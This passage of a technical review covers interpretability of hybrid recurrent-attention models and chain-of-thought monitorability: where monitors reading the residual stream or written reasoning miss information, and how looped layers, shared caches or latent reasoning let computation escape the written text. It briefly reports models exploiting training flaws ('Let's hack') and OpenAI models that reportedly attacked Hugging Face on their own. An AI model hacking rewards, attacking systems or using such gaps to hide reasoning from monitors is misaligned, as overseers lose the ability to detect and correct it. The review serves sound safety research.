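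| Fact editing | A different weight matrix | 2.8 billion |
| Attention maps | Weights computed from the state update | 2.8 billion |
| Relevance propagation | New rules at three places | 2.8 billion |
| Attention knock-out | Only a cruder version works | 2.8 billion |

The residual stream explains most of this pattern. Mamba and RWKV have one, and the tools that needed no change use only the residual stream. The other tools depend on how a particular layer works, so researchers may have to adapt them again for each new kind of layer.

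The tested models are much smaller than those in use. Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as the RWKV model in the steering tests and about 17,000 times as many as the largest recurrent model in the autoencoder comparison. Kimi K3's recurrent layers can also overwrite what the state holds under a key, while the versions of Mamba and RWKV in these experiments mainly let old content fade. Pitorro and Treviso expect that LaTIM could be adapted to DeltaNet, which also overwrites, but they tested it only on Mamba.

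## What do the standard tools miss inside hybrid models?

The standard tools mainly miss what is in the recurrent state. Tools that read the residual stream work on hybrids, but at each token they show only what a recurrent layer writes, not what its state keeps for later. Attention maps leave out the recurrent layers entirely. Experiments from late 2026 suggest that the state's contents matter. In most of the hybrids tested, the state largely determines which language the model answers in, and recurrent layers help determine what the attention layers look up. Kimi K3 complicates matters further because its layers no longer simply add their outputs to one running total.

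### Sparse autoencoders for a hybrid

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Alibaba team that builds the Qwen models, is an open set of SAEs for seven models. Three are Qwen3 transformers and four are Qwen3.5 hybrids with 2 to 35 billion parameters. The team trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, so most of its SAEs are at recurrent layers.

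The paper never discusses this. It sorts the models by whether they have experts and calls all their layers transformer layers. The experiments that name their models use Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which are all transformers. In Qwen3, for example, a handful of features identified toxic English text with an F1 score above 0.90 (1 is perfect), without a separately trained classifier. The release shows that SAEs can be trained on a hybrid's residual stream with few features that never activate, but it doesn't show how useful the learned features are.

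The release also covers only the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that similar sets for Llama and Gemma include SAEs for the separate outputs of attention and feed-forward layers. Qwen-Scope has no SAEs for a recurrent layer's separate output or its state.

### A probe that could predict but not steer

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) tested steering on the largest of these hybrids. Yap trained nine SAEs, some at recurrent layers and some at attention layers, then trained probes on their features to predict five traits, such as autonomy and eagerness to use tools. Mapping a probe's weights back through the SAE gave a steering vector for the residual stream.

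The autonomy vector worked well. In 50 simulated agent tasks, steering cut the share of the model's tool calls that were questions to the user from 78% to 5%, and raised the number of other tool calls per task from 0.3 to 2.1.

Two of the other probes read the same SAE at the same layer and were about equally accurate, explaining 79% and 80% of the variance in their traits. The vector for eagerness to use tools made the model use more tools. The vector for willingness to take risks mostly made it stop acting, and the model called no tool in 70% of tasks, compared with 38% without steering. Yap calls this direction "causally inert", which is slightly too strong. One of the paper's tables shows a modest rise in risky tool calls, though it would not remain significant after the paper's own correction for multiple tests. Still, the probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model used what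 the probe had found, which can also happen in a transformer.

Another result may be specific to hybrids. Steering for autonomy had a detectable effect when applied only while the model processed the prompt, but not when applied only while it generated text. Yap concludes that the model commits to a behaviour while processing the prompt and carries that commitment in its recurrent state. That is possible, but the attention layers' KV cache also preserves the steered prompt, and Yap had no transformer for comparison. Settling this would require separating the effects of the state from those of the cache. Steering during generation may also add something, since steering throughout had a larger effect than steering the prompt alone (1.01 standard deviations against 0.61).

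### Separating the cache from the state

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, did this with a method they call *split-prefill*:

1. The model reads a context, such as a short dictionary or an instruction, and the researchers save its KV cache and its recurrent state.
2. They keep one of the two and reset the other.
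3. The model reads a question in the normal way and answers it.

The experiments used four small tasks. Two required exact recall, one of a value in a dictionary and the other of the item at a given position in a list. In the third, the context specified which language the model should answer in, and in the fourth, the context described a persona, such as a pirate. With both memories intact, the three models in the table scored 94–100% on the first three tasks and 69–99% on persona.

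| Score (%) | Qwen3.5-4B, cache only | Qwen3.5-4B, state only | Kimi Linear, cache only | Kimi Linear, state only | Falcon-H1-34B, cache only | Falcon-H1-34B, state only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary | 89 | 0 | 94 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| List position | 98 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 96 | 2 |
| Language | 1 | 70 | 0 | 77 | 25 | 41 |
| Persona | 14 | 49 | 14 | 80 | 33 | 18 |

The recall result held in all nine models tested, none of which found a dictionary value from the state alone. The language result held in eight of the nine, which followed the instruction 55–83% of the time with only the state and at most 8% with only the cache.

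Falcon-H1-34B is the exception. For persona, the usual pattern reversed in that model and, slightly, in the 7-billion-parameter Falcon. Falcon models run attention and recurrence side by side within each layer. This design alone can't explain the reversal, because the 3-billion-parameter version shares it and showed the usual pattern. The 34-billion-parameter result comes from only one random seed, but it is a reason not to assume that the division of labour holds in much larger hybrids.

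### Naming a language without using it

In the researchers' clearest example, the instruction is to answer only in French. With only the cache, the model replies "Hello!" to an English greeting but correctly says "French" when asked which language it should use. With only the state, it replies "Bonjour!" to the greeting and "Français" to the question.

They repeated the question about the language with 20 languages. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name 90% of the time and its native name 5% of the time. With only the state, it gave the English name 10% of the time and the native name 95% of the time. Two other models showed the same pattern, but Falcon-H1-3B gave the native name only 10% of the time with the state alone, although it usually followed the instruction in the larger test.

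A researcher who studies a hybrid through its attention layers could therefore find that the model has access to an instruction, and can even report it, without learning whether the model will follow it.

### Swapping the two memories

Resetting half of a model's memory puts it in a condition that never occurs in normal use, which might itself cause some of the failures. The researchers therefore tried a *state-swap* as well. They prepared two contexts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction, then combined the cache from the first with the state from the second. The answer should contain the value from the first context and be in the language of the second.

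Both parts were right in every case for Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, in 98–100% of cases for Kimi Linear, and in 71–72% for Falcon-H1-34B. This is better evidence than split-prefill provides, because both memories come from normal text, although the combination is still artificial.

The state retains some of the context, and it seems to keep the general topic of a list better than its exact words. The researchers gave the models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether "sleep" had been on them. With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes 87% of the time, compared with 10% for absent words unrelated to the list. With only the cache, it never made either mistake.

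Afendulev and colleagues caution that their experiments show how each memory affects the output, not everything it contains. They leave training probes on the state to future work. The zero recall scores also don't show that a state can't store facts, since purely recurrent models do recall some. A hybrid may learn to rely on attention for exact recall.

They also describe a software problem that could mislead other researchers. Many public implementations use a restored state only when they process the next text one token at a time. If they process a whole question at once, they start from an empty state and report no error. The restored state then looks useless because the model never received it. In one model, restoring the state changed the output scores by 0.0000 until the team entered the question token by token.

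### How recurrent layers direct attention

Recurrent layers contribute to recall even though facts pass through the attention layers. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that recurrent layers build the query that attention uses for the lookup.

The researchers gave models a dictionary of eight entries, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one value. Qwen3.5-9B has eight blocks of three recurrent layers, with an attention layer after each block. When the researchers cut the model off after different layers, recall stayed at chance until they included layer 19, an attention layer. They call this layer the reader and the recurrent block just before it the *Address block*.

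The researchers tested the Address block with two prompts that had the same dictionary but asked about different words, "banana" and "ginger". They copied the block's output at the last token of the banana prompt into the ginger prompt. In 97–99% of cases, depending on the format, the model then gave the value for banana, even though the prompt still asked about ginger. Copying any other block's output had no effect.

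The first block has a different role, which the researchers call *Encode*. Removing it reduced accuracy to 1%, but a fixed linear map applied to each token separately could replace it and restore accuracy to 100%. For this task, it only has to preserve which word is which. (The replacement did make the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.)

Two common ways of looking for important parts would have missed the Address block:

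- Removing a part and checking whether the model still works would have suggested that the block is unnecessary. Accuracy stayed at 100% without it, because later attention layers recovered the answer. But the reader's attention to the correct entry fell from 83% to 6%.
- Patching one layer at a time would have found nothing in the two Qwen models that the researchers checked this way. No single layer in the block changed the answer, while the three together did.

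In two larger models, Qwen3.5 with 27 and 35 billion parameters, copying a single whole block did not redirect the answer. Copying several blocks together did, in 98% of cases for the 27B model and 75% for the 35B model. A hybrid the size of Kimi K3 might spread the computation across even more blocks.

### The same block in another model family

The researchers also moved Address blocks between Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2 instead of Gated DeltaNet. Because the two families represent information in different coordinates, the researchers fitted linear maps to translate between them, without changing either model's weights.

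Granite's 7-billion-parameter model has two Address blocks. When the researchers removed both, the model got no answers right. When they inserted the block from Qwen3.5-9B instead, it got 94% right. A linear map alone reached only 14%, so the inserted block must have contributed substantially. Swaps between the two smaller models worked in both directions, with scores of 92% and 95%.

The reverse swap between the larger models worked poorly. The researchers cut off Qwen's later layers to stop them from compensating. Qwen's accuracy was then 75% with its own blocks, 46% with Granite's, and 35% with no block at all. The successful swaps are still encouraging for interpretability because they suggest that findings about one kind of recurrent layer can sometimes carry over to another, but they concern only one narrow task.

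### Recall after the last attention layer

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studies questions that require two lookups. Suppose the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. To say where the ball is, a model must first look up who owns it, then use Alice's name as the key to look up her location.

They copied the residual stream at the last token from one story into another in which Alice was somewhere else. If the stream already contained the final answer, the model should give Alice's place in the first story. If the stream contained only the key, the model should give her place in the second. They also arranged the facts to detect whether the stream instead pointed to a position in the list.

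In the striped hybrids, recurrent layers carried the key forward and attention layers turned it into an answer. In Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA hybrid, attention accounted for 95% of this conversion, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens are attention layers. This agrees with Zeng and colleagues' finding that recurrent layers determine what to look up and attention looks it up. The stream also carried some information about position. When the key and the position pointed to different places, the key's place ranked first 28–39% of the time, which is more than the 14% expected by chance but much less than when they agreed.

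The two studies differ on where recall ends. Kale and colleagues also tested the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. They replaced only those layers' memories, using memories from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this made the model more likely to answer with Alice's new place. The odds of the new place over the old one rose by a factor of up to 2.7, which would turn an even chance into 73%. The model's first choice usually stayed the same. When they also left out the last attention layer's update, the new place overtook the old one in an additional 22% of stories in Nemotron-H.

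A hybrid's state can therefore store facts in a form the model uses, even though Afendulev and colleagues measured no exact recall from the state alone. The effect is weak, and it isn't clear which models have it. A 9-billion-parameter NVIDIA model showed it, but the 12-billion-parameter model it was pruned and distilled from did not. Kimi K3 can't use this route because its last layer is an attention layer.

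Kale and colleagues also found a limit to probes that resembles Yap's. After an attention layer had used the key, a probe could still read it from the residual stream, even where copying the stream no longer had any effect through that layer.

### What the residual stream doesn't show

These results support a specific concern about residual-stream tools. A recurrent layer writes S_t q_t to the stream (after some further processing), and the rest of the state stays where it is. Suppose a state holds one value v under the key k = (1, 0), so S = vkᵀ. If the current query is q = (0, 1), the output is

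S q = v(kᵀq) = 0

At this token, the layer adds nothing about v to the stream, so an SAE or probe there can't detect v from this layer's output. If a later token has the query (1, 0), the layer returns v in full. A head of width 128 outputs 128 numbers per token, but its state holds 16,384. Recovering the whole state from its outputs would take 128 sufficiently different queries while the state stayed unchanged.

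Zeng and colleagues found this gap in a real model. They copied the Address block's recurrent state from one prompt to another just before the last token, and the answer changed in 99% of cases. When they instead copied the residual stream entering the block at the last token, the answer never changed. The information that determined the lookup was in the state and had not yet reached the stream at that token in a form the model used. A probe on the stream at that point would probably miss it, but a probe a few layers later might find it.

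The concern has limits, because everything in a recurrent state got there through the residual stream at earlier tokens, and a researcher who recorded the stream throughout could have seen it go in. A transformer also keeps most of its memory outside the current token's stream, but its cache entries don't change once written, so what a researcher learned about a token remains true of its entry. A recurrent state keeps changing as the model reads. To know what is left of an earlier instruction, the researcher has to follow all the forgetting and overwriting since then, or examine the state itself.

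The gap therefore matters most for monitors that read only a few tokens or layers, for example to save compute. These experiments show that states carry instructions that affect later behaviour. They don't show that a state could conceal a hidden goal or trigger from a monitor, because none of them involved a model that had one.

Earlier work on RWKV and Mamba showed that researchers can copy, swap and steer recurrent states. They still lack a good way to read those states, such as a set of labelled features like the one Qwen-Scope provides for the residual stream.

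Attention maps cover only 8 of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-9B and 24 of the 93 in Kimi K3. In the dictionary task, a map of layer 19 would show the model attending to the right entry but not why it chose that entry. To map the recurrent layers as well, researchers would have to adapt a method such as LaTIM to layers that overwrite their state.

### Attention Residuals

Kimi K3 also changes the residual stream itself. In a standard model, each layer's input is the sum of the token's original vector e and all earlier layer outputs δ:

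x_l = e + δ_1 + … + δ_(l−1)

Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced this sum with a weighted average. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out the method, the input becomes

x_l = α_(l,0) e + α_(l,1) δ_1 + … + α_(l,l−1) δ_(l−1)

The weights α come from a softmax, as in ordinary attention, but each layer attends to the outputs of earlier layers at the same token rather than to earlier tokens. It scores those outputs by comparing them with its one learned query. Suppose a layer scores three earlier outputs 2, 0 and 0. Their weights are then 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the next layer scores the same three outputs 0, 2 and 0, and gives hardly any weight to anything else, the first output's weight drops from 0.79 to 0.11.

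Chen and colleagues trained a 48-billion-parameter model of the Kimi Linear design this way, and it improved on every task they tested. Raschka's page *Attention Residuals* describes the gains as consistent but modest and puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% when running the model.

The full method has to keep every earlier output. A version that needs less memory groups layers into blocks, adds up the outputs within each block as usual, and applies the weights to the block totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another recent model that uses this version, with four attention layers and four feed-forward layers per block. Kimi K3 appears to use it too, since a diagram in Moonshot's launch post for *Kimi K3* shows layers drawing on earlier blocks.

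### Tools that assume a running total

Several standard tools rely on the sum. The formula suggests how each would have to change, though experiments might turn up other problems.

Activation patching would need the largest change. In a standard model, everything that earlier layers contribute at a token reaches later layers through the residual stream, so replacing the stream at one depth replaces all those contributions. With Attention Residuals, later layers can use earlier outputs directly and bypass the patch. To repeat Kale and colleagues' transplants on Kimi K3, a researcher would have to replace all the stored block totals as well as the current one. The Kimi Linear model that Afendulev and colleagues tested has the same kind of recurrent layer as Kimi K3, but Moonshot released it before introducing Attention Residuals.

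Steering is also less predictable. A vector added to a standard stream stays there for all later layers. Under the new method, a vector added only to one layer's input reaches later layers only through that layer's output. A vector added to a stored output reaches later layers directly, but each layer applies its own weight to that output. The weight varies from token to token, and the added vector itself can change it.

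When each layer makes its own mixture, it is less clear which vector to read with the logit lens partway through the model.

Probes and SAEs can still run on any layer's input, but that input may contain very little of an earlier output that a later layer will weight heavily. This resembles the problem with recurrent states, except that the unread information is in earlier layers rather than earlier tokens. The layer problem should be easier to deal with, because the model keeps the block totals separate and a researcher can read each one directly. The weights also show how much each layer draws on each earlier block, which a standard transformer doesn't record.

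## Does monitoring a model's written reasoning depend on the transformer's design?

Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends partly on the transformer's design. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out a long chain of reasoning only by writing some of it down, where people and other models can read it. The recurrent layers in today's hybrid models loosen this limit only moderately. Models that loop their layers many times, or that reason in hidden vectors, can carry out long reasoning without writing it down. Even in an ordinary transformer, the limit doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is complete or honest, and it matters only for tasks that need long reasoning.

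### Why a transformer has to write long reasoning down

A transformer with 40 layers can be drawn as a grid, with the tokens running from left to right and the layers stacked from bottom to top. Each layer here is an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Within each token, information moves up from one layer to the next. Attention also moves it to the right, from earlier tokens to later ones. Nothing inside the grid moves it down, so a result from layer 30 of one token can affect layer 31 of the next token but not layer 5.

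Every path therefore ends after 40 layers, however many tokens it crosses. To continue, the model has to write a token, which enters layer 1 as new input. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a chain of computation can run through about 40,000 layers, but it has to pass through a written token at least once every 40. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show theoretically that written steps give a transformer an ability it otherwise lacks, to do serial computation, where each step needs the result of the one before.

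### The safety case

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this can work because models that exploit flaws in their training tasks often say so openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026. According to one policy expert, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

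Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks for which a model *needs* to write out its reasoning and tasks for which it only *tends* to. The need is a stronger basis for safety, because a tendency can disappear with further training. But the need helps prevent the worst harms only if causing them requires long reasoning. The group thinks this is likely for acts that require planning and avoiding detection, such as sabotage, but calls it an open question.

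The grid argument also shows only that some of the reasoning must pass through the text, not that people can understand it. The safety case relies on training to make the text understandable, because a model that has learned from human writing tends to use words as people do.

### Measuring what a model can do without writing

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) express the argument numerically using *opaque serial depth*. This is the length of the longest chain of basic operations that a model can run between two points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. They count operations rather than layers because it is unclear what should count as a layer when designs differ.

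Each basic operation takes at most two numbers. Adding four numbers therefore takes two rounds, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds. The paper's simplest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer has a depth of 2, the second has a depth of 4 and the output has a depth of 3, for a total of 9.

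Formally, a model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit, within a size limit, that computes the same function. Without the limit, a giant table of answers could make a long computation look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 transformers at their maximum text length, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Text length accounts for only 340 of the 11,662.

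They also worked out how depth grows in other designs. The table applies their formulas, leaving out constant factors, to a model with 40 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. The calculation for hidden reasoning assumes 10,000 steps.

| Design | How depth grows | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | layers × (log text length + log width) | 1,160 |
| Text diffusion, if every draft is readable | as in one pass of the network | 1,160 |
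| Recurrent network in general | (layers + text length) × log width | 1.6 million |
| Reasoning in hidden vectors | layers × steps × (log text length + log width) | 11.6 million |
| Unreadable memory kept between conversations | no bound | – |

Because the constants are missing, only the very large differences mean anything.

### Linear recurrence adds only moderate depth

The figure for recurrent networks would be alarming if it applied to hybrids such as Kimi K3, which is mostly made of recurrent layers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, explain why it doesn't. The AI safety group Redwood Research, where they did this work, uses a similar measure, and for an ordinary transformer it comes to roughly

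L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width and S the length of the text. For the example model, that is 40 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 3,280. Doubling the length of the text adds only 40, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. (The two groups count operations differently, so their figures aren't comparable. By Redwood's count, the layers of the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters have a depth of about 1,900.)

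Mamba and delta-rule layers have linear updates, which a chip can merge in pairs, so 4,096 updates take 12 rounds. In Mamba-2, each merge needs about two operations in a row, a multiplication and an addition, or about 24 in total. In a delta-rule layer, each merge multiplies two matrices. With a head of width 128, every entry of the result is a sum of 128 products, which takes 8 operations in a row, or about 100 over the 12 rounds. Both totals are far below 4,096. The choice of what to store, forget and overwrite depends on the layer's input, not its state, so a chain of nonlinear steps still has to move up through the layers.

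The extra depth does give delta-rule layers an ability that Mamba lacks. Mamba-2 multiplies its state by one number per token, and a product of numbers is the same in any order, so this step can't track a series of swaps whose order matters. According to complexity theory, Mamba has the same limit here as the transformer. A delta-rule layer multiplies its state by matrices, whose product depends on the order, so with sign reversal it can track the swaps, as in the Olmo Hybrid tests.

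A hybrid may therefore do some bookkeeping internally that a transformer would have to write out, where a monitor could read it. This doesn't mean that the hybrid can run long chains of arbitrary reasoning internally, because even a long series of swaps reduces to a few rounds of merging.

Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-weight reasoning model has a depth above 17,000. They find it somewhat concerning that Kimi K3 has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does too, but they attribute that to a flaw in their measure, which gives full weight to long chains of operations that take very little compute.

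### Loops and hidden vectors

A nonlinear recurrent layer such as an LSTM has no such shortcut, so its depth grows with every token. Few large language models use these layers, but two newer approaches can also make a model much deeper.

A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times for each token. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model, so a model that loops only a few times is no more opaque than a deep transformer. But a developer can add loops without adding parameters, and depth grows in proportion to the number of loops.

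The bound no longer holds if different loops share a KV cache. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a LessWrong post by MBaert (2026), describes a model that makes up to 10 passes per token but has cache space for only 5. The sixth pass overwrites what the first pass stored. On the next token's first pass, the model reads a result from the previous token's sixth pass, so information has moved from a later pass to an earlier one without passing through a written token. Each token can add five passes to the chain, so 1,000 tokens can add 5,000. The model would still have to write those tokens, but they could be meaningless filler.

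Other models reason in hidden vectors, which researchers call latent reasoning. Meta's COCONUT feeds the model's final vector back into the first layer instead of turning it into a token. After 1,000 such steps, the computation is 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. Each step can also carry much more information, since a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536.

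Some methods fall between written and hidden reasoning. One adds new tokens that have no human meaning, and another feeds the model a weighted blend of several tokens. Sheffield and colleagues count both as hidden reasoning, because the model did not learn from human material what these inputs stand for.

*OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a 2025 Google paper in which a small stack of layers, looped several times, came close to a much taller stack on many reasoning tasks. For example, 12 layers looped twice would approach an ordinary model with 24. Looping saves parameters, which gives developers a commercial reason to use it. The case for latent reasoning at large scale is weaker, because no leading developer has said that a released model reasons the way COCONUT does.

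### Diffusion models and the order of the text

A diffusion language model starts with masked or noisy text and refines all positions in parallel, often over hundreds of steps. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) used sparse autoencoders to see when four such models settle the content of a text. In MDLM (124 million parameters), the features for topic reached half their final change after 2% of the steps, and those for sentiment after 23%. In Dream (7 billion parameters), all of the change came in the last quarter of the steps.

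A monitor can read an ordinary model's reasoning from start to finish, but for MDLM it would have to follow hundreds of drafts. The topic would be largely settled while most of the text was still blank.

Opaque serial depth does not capture this problem, because a diffusion model scores no higher than a transformer of the same size if every draft counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may still lose something important, since its drafts need not lay out the reasoning as an explanation. Sheffield and colleagues also expect the drafts to be less legible than ordinary written reasoning.

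Some diffusion models, such as Google DeepMind's 26-billion-parameter DiffusionGemma, also pass hidden vectors from one step to the next, which makes them deep as well. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) presents a way to compress those vectors into readable tokens, so hidden states can sometimes be interpreted. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods can fully replace written reasoning and predict that the methods will work less well on larger models.

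Zhou and colleagues write that diffusion models have recently become competitive with models that write from left to right. But the ones they studied have at most 8 billion parameters, and no leading general-purpose model appears to be a diffusion model.

### Is GPT-6 Astra a looped model?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, may be the first leading model with looped layers. This claim comes from an anonymous source in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. OpenAI has not published the design. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) points out that Pachocki did not deny the looping. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

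If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down long reasoning, because a factor of two in depth is small compared with the factor of a thousand that COCONUT's approach could provide. But a factor of two still matters, since open-weight models have gained little depth since GPT-4, and Sheffield and colleagues equate a doubling with years of ordinary scaling. They add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

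Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers gave both models a range of tasks and asked another model, the monitor, what they had done, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. When the monitor saw only the written reasoning, it did worse on Astra at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when the reasoning was longer.

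Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, rejects looping as the explanation for Astra's shorter written reasoning, although a deeper model would need to write less. He calls Astra likely the best model he has used. According to the summary in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the related model Sol for similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is less interpretable.

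Both explanations fit the shorter reasoning, and both could be true. Neither easily explains two tests in which Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. In one, on health questions, a deliberate change in the set-up shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning seemed independent of the change. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause of the overall drop unclear but think greater depth may have contributed significantly.

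Models still seem to need to write out their reasoning so far. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability results, which OpenAI did, and suggested that they record in the system card any decision to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning can't be monitored. Whether that suggestion applies to Astra depends on how much the model loops, and Pachocki said OpenAI would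 share more about the design later.

### Written reasoning is already an imperfect guide

Korbak and colleagues never claimed that a chain of thought shows everything a transformer computes. They cite several studies in which it was incomplete, and they warn that a model could keep harmful reasoning in its activations while writing only harmless text. Of the four threats to monitoring that they list, only one is a new architecture. The others come from training:

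- Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not the reasoning is readable, so the text may drift away from ordinary English.
- Developers may train the reasoning itself to be short or to look acceptable, which can make it less faithful to how the model reached its answer.
- Training the final answers to look good can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

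Opaque serial depth doesn't measure any of these threats. Sheffield and colleagues designed it for developers to calculate before training, so its value stays the same even if a model's reasoning later becomes gibberish. A developer who wants to know whether monitoring works also has to test the trained model.

A model's need for written reasoning can also shrink without a change of architecture. If a model of the same depth learns to do more in a single pass, it can solve more tasks without written steps. Kahn reports that Pachocki told critics he expects monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Pachocki has an interest in saying so, but *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also finds that recent progress in reasoning without writing is casting doubt on the future of monitoring.

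That paper offers a partial remedy, which is to train models explicitly to make their reasoning more informative to a monitor. This improved monitoring both for models that had become hard to monitor and for models that had not. It is not yet known how well the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Such training can strengthen a model's tendency to write its reasoning down, but a model deep enough to plan a harmful act without writing out its reasoning would still have no need to do so, and monitoring it would depend entirely on that tendency.

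## Could AI-run research move models away from the transformer?

AI-run research has made alternatives to the transformer easier to build, but there is little sign so far that AI systems would choose them without human direction. AI systems now write much of the low-level code that a new kind of layer needs to run fast, and the lack of such code used to make the transformer hard to replace. Systems that search for new architectures have found improvements, but most are small changes to designs that people had already published, and no released large model appears to use any of them.

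### AI-written kernels

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as attention or a recurrent update. Without a fast kernel, a good layer can look too slow to be worth using. Engineers have spent years writing fast kernels for softmax attention, and much less time on kernels for rival designs.

Moonshot reports in its launch post for *Kimi K3* that an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation late in development. The company also gave several models up to 24 hours each to profile, rewrite and time kernels in four tasks. The tasks covered Kimi Delta Attention, Attention Residuals and a compressed form of softmax attention, on chips from NVIDIA and another vendor. Kimi K3 did about as well as Claude Fable 5 and much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

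The first two of those components are Moonshot's own departures from the standard transformer, so a developer with such a model no longer has to wait for outside programmers to support an unusual design. Moonshot is describing its own product, though, and its post gives no figure for the time saved. Some kernels in the test also used small shortcuts in numerical precision, which Moonshot considered acceptable. Similar shortcuts could do more harm in recurrent layers, which are more sensitive to rounding than attention is.

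Other teams have had similar success on narrower tasks. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), general-purpose coding agents wrote kernels for sparse attention and mixture-of-experts layers on NVIDIA's B200. They used about 1.9 billion tokens, and no team member wrote or tuned any of the code by hand. But Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* that agents with expert direction and good reference code produced faster kernels than agents working alone.

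A new layer also needs more than a fast kernel. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and Mars, 2026) points out that most kernel-writing tools are tested on isolated operations and leave developers to fit the code back into the model. Olmo Hybrid's troubles in vLLM and MiniMax's with prefix caching arose in the software around the kernel. Kimi K3 has built one larger piece of software, a compiler that turns high-level code into GPU programs, which Moonshot used to train a small GPT model from start to finish.

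### Who gains more from cheap kernels?

AI-written kernels help the transformer too. According to Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made one kernel in Gemini 23% faster, which cut the model's training time by 1%. (The kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time.)

But the established design has less to gain from better kernels. The best published kernel for softmax attention on a B200 reaches 71% of the chip's peak speed, so even a perfect one would be only 1.4 times as fast. A new layer whose first kernel reaches 10% of the peak could in principle become ten times as fast. Making kernels easier to write should narrow the gap between the two designs if the new layer consists mostly of matrix products.

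If a new architecture doesn't rely mainly on matrix multiplication, better code can't help much, because its other operations stay slow on current hardware even when an AI writes the kernel. Automation therefore reduces the software disadvantage described in Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery", but most of the hardware disadvantage remains.

That could change if AI also made chips much cheaper to design. In a 48-hour run, Kimi K3 designed a chip for a tiny model with its own architecture, and in simulation the chip generated more than 8,700 tokens per second. The design is far from a competitive product because it uses an old 45-nanometre process and runs at only 100 MHz, and nobody has reported manufacturing it.

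### ASI-Arch and its 105 designs

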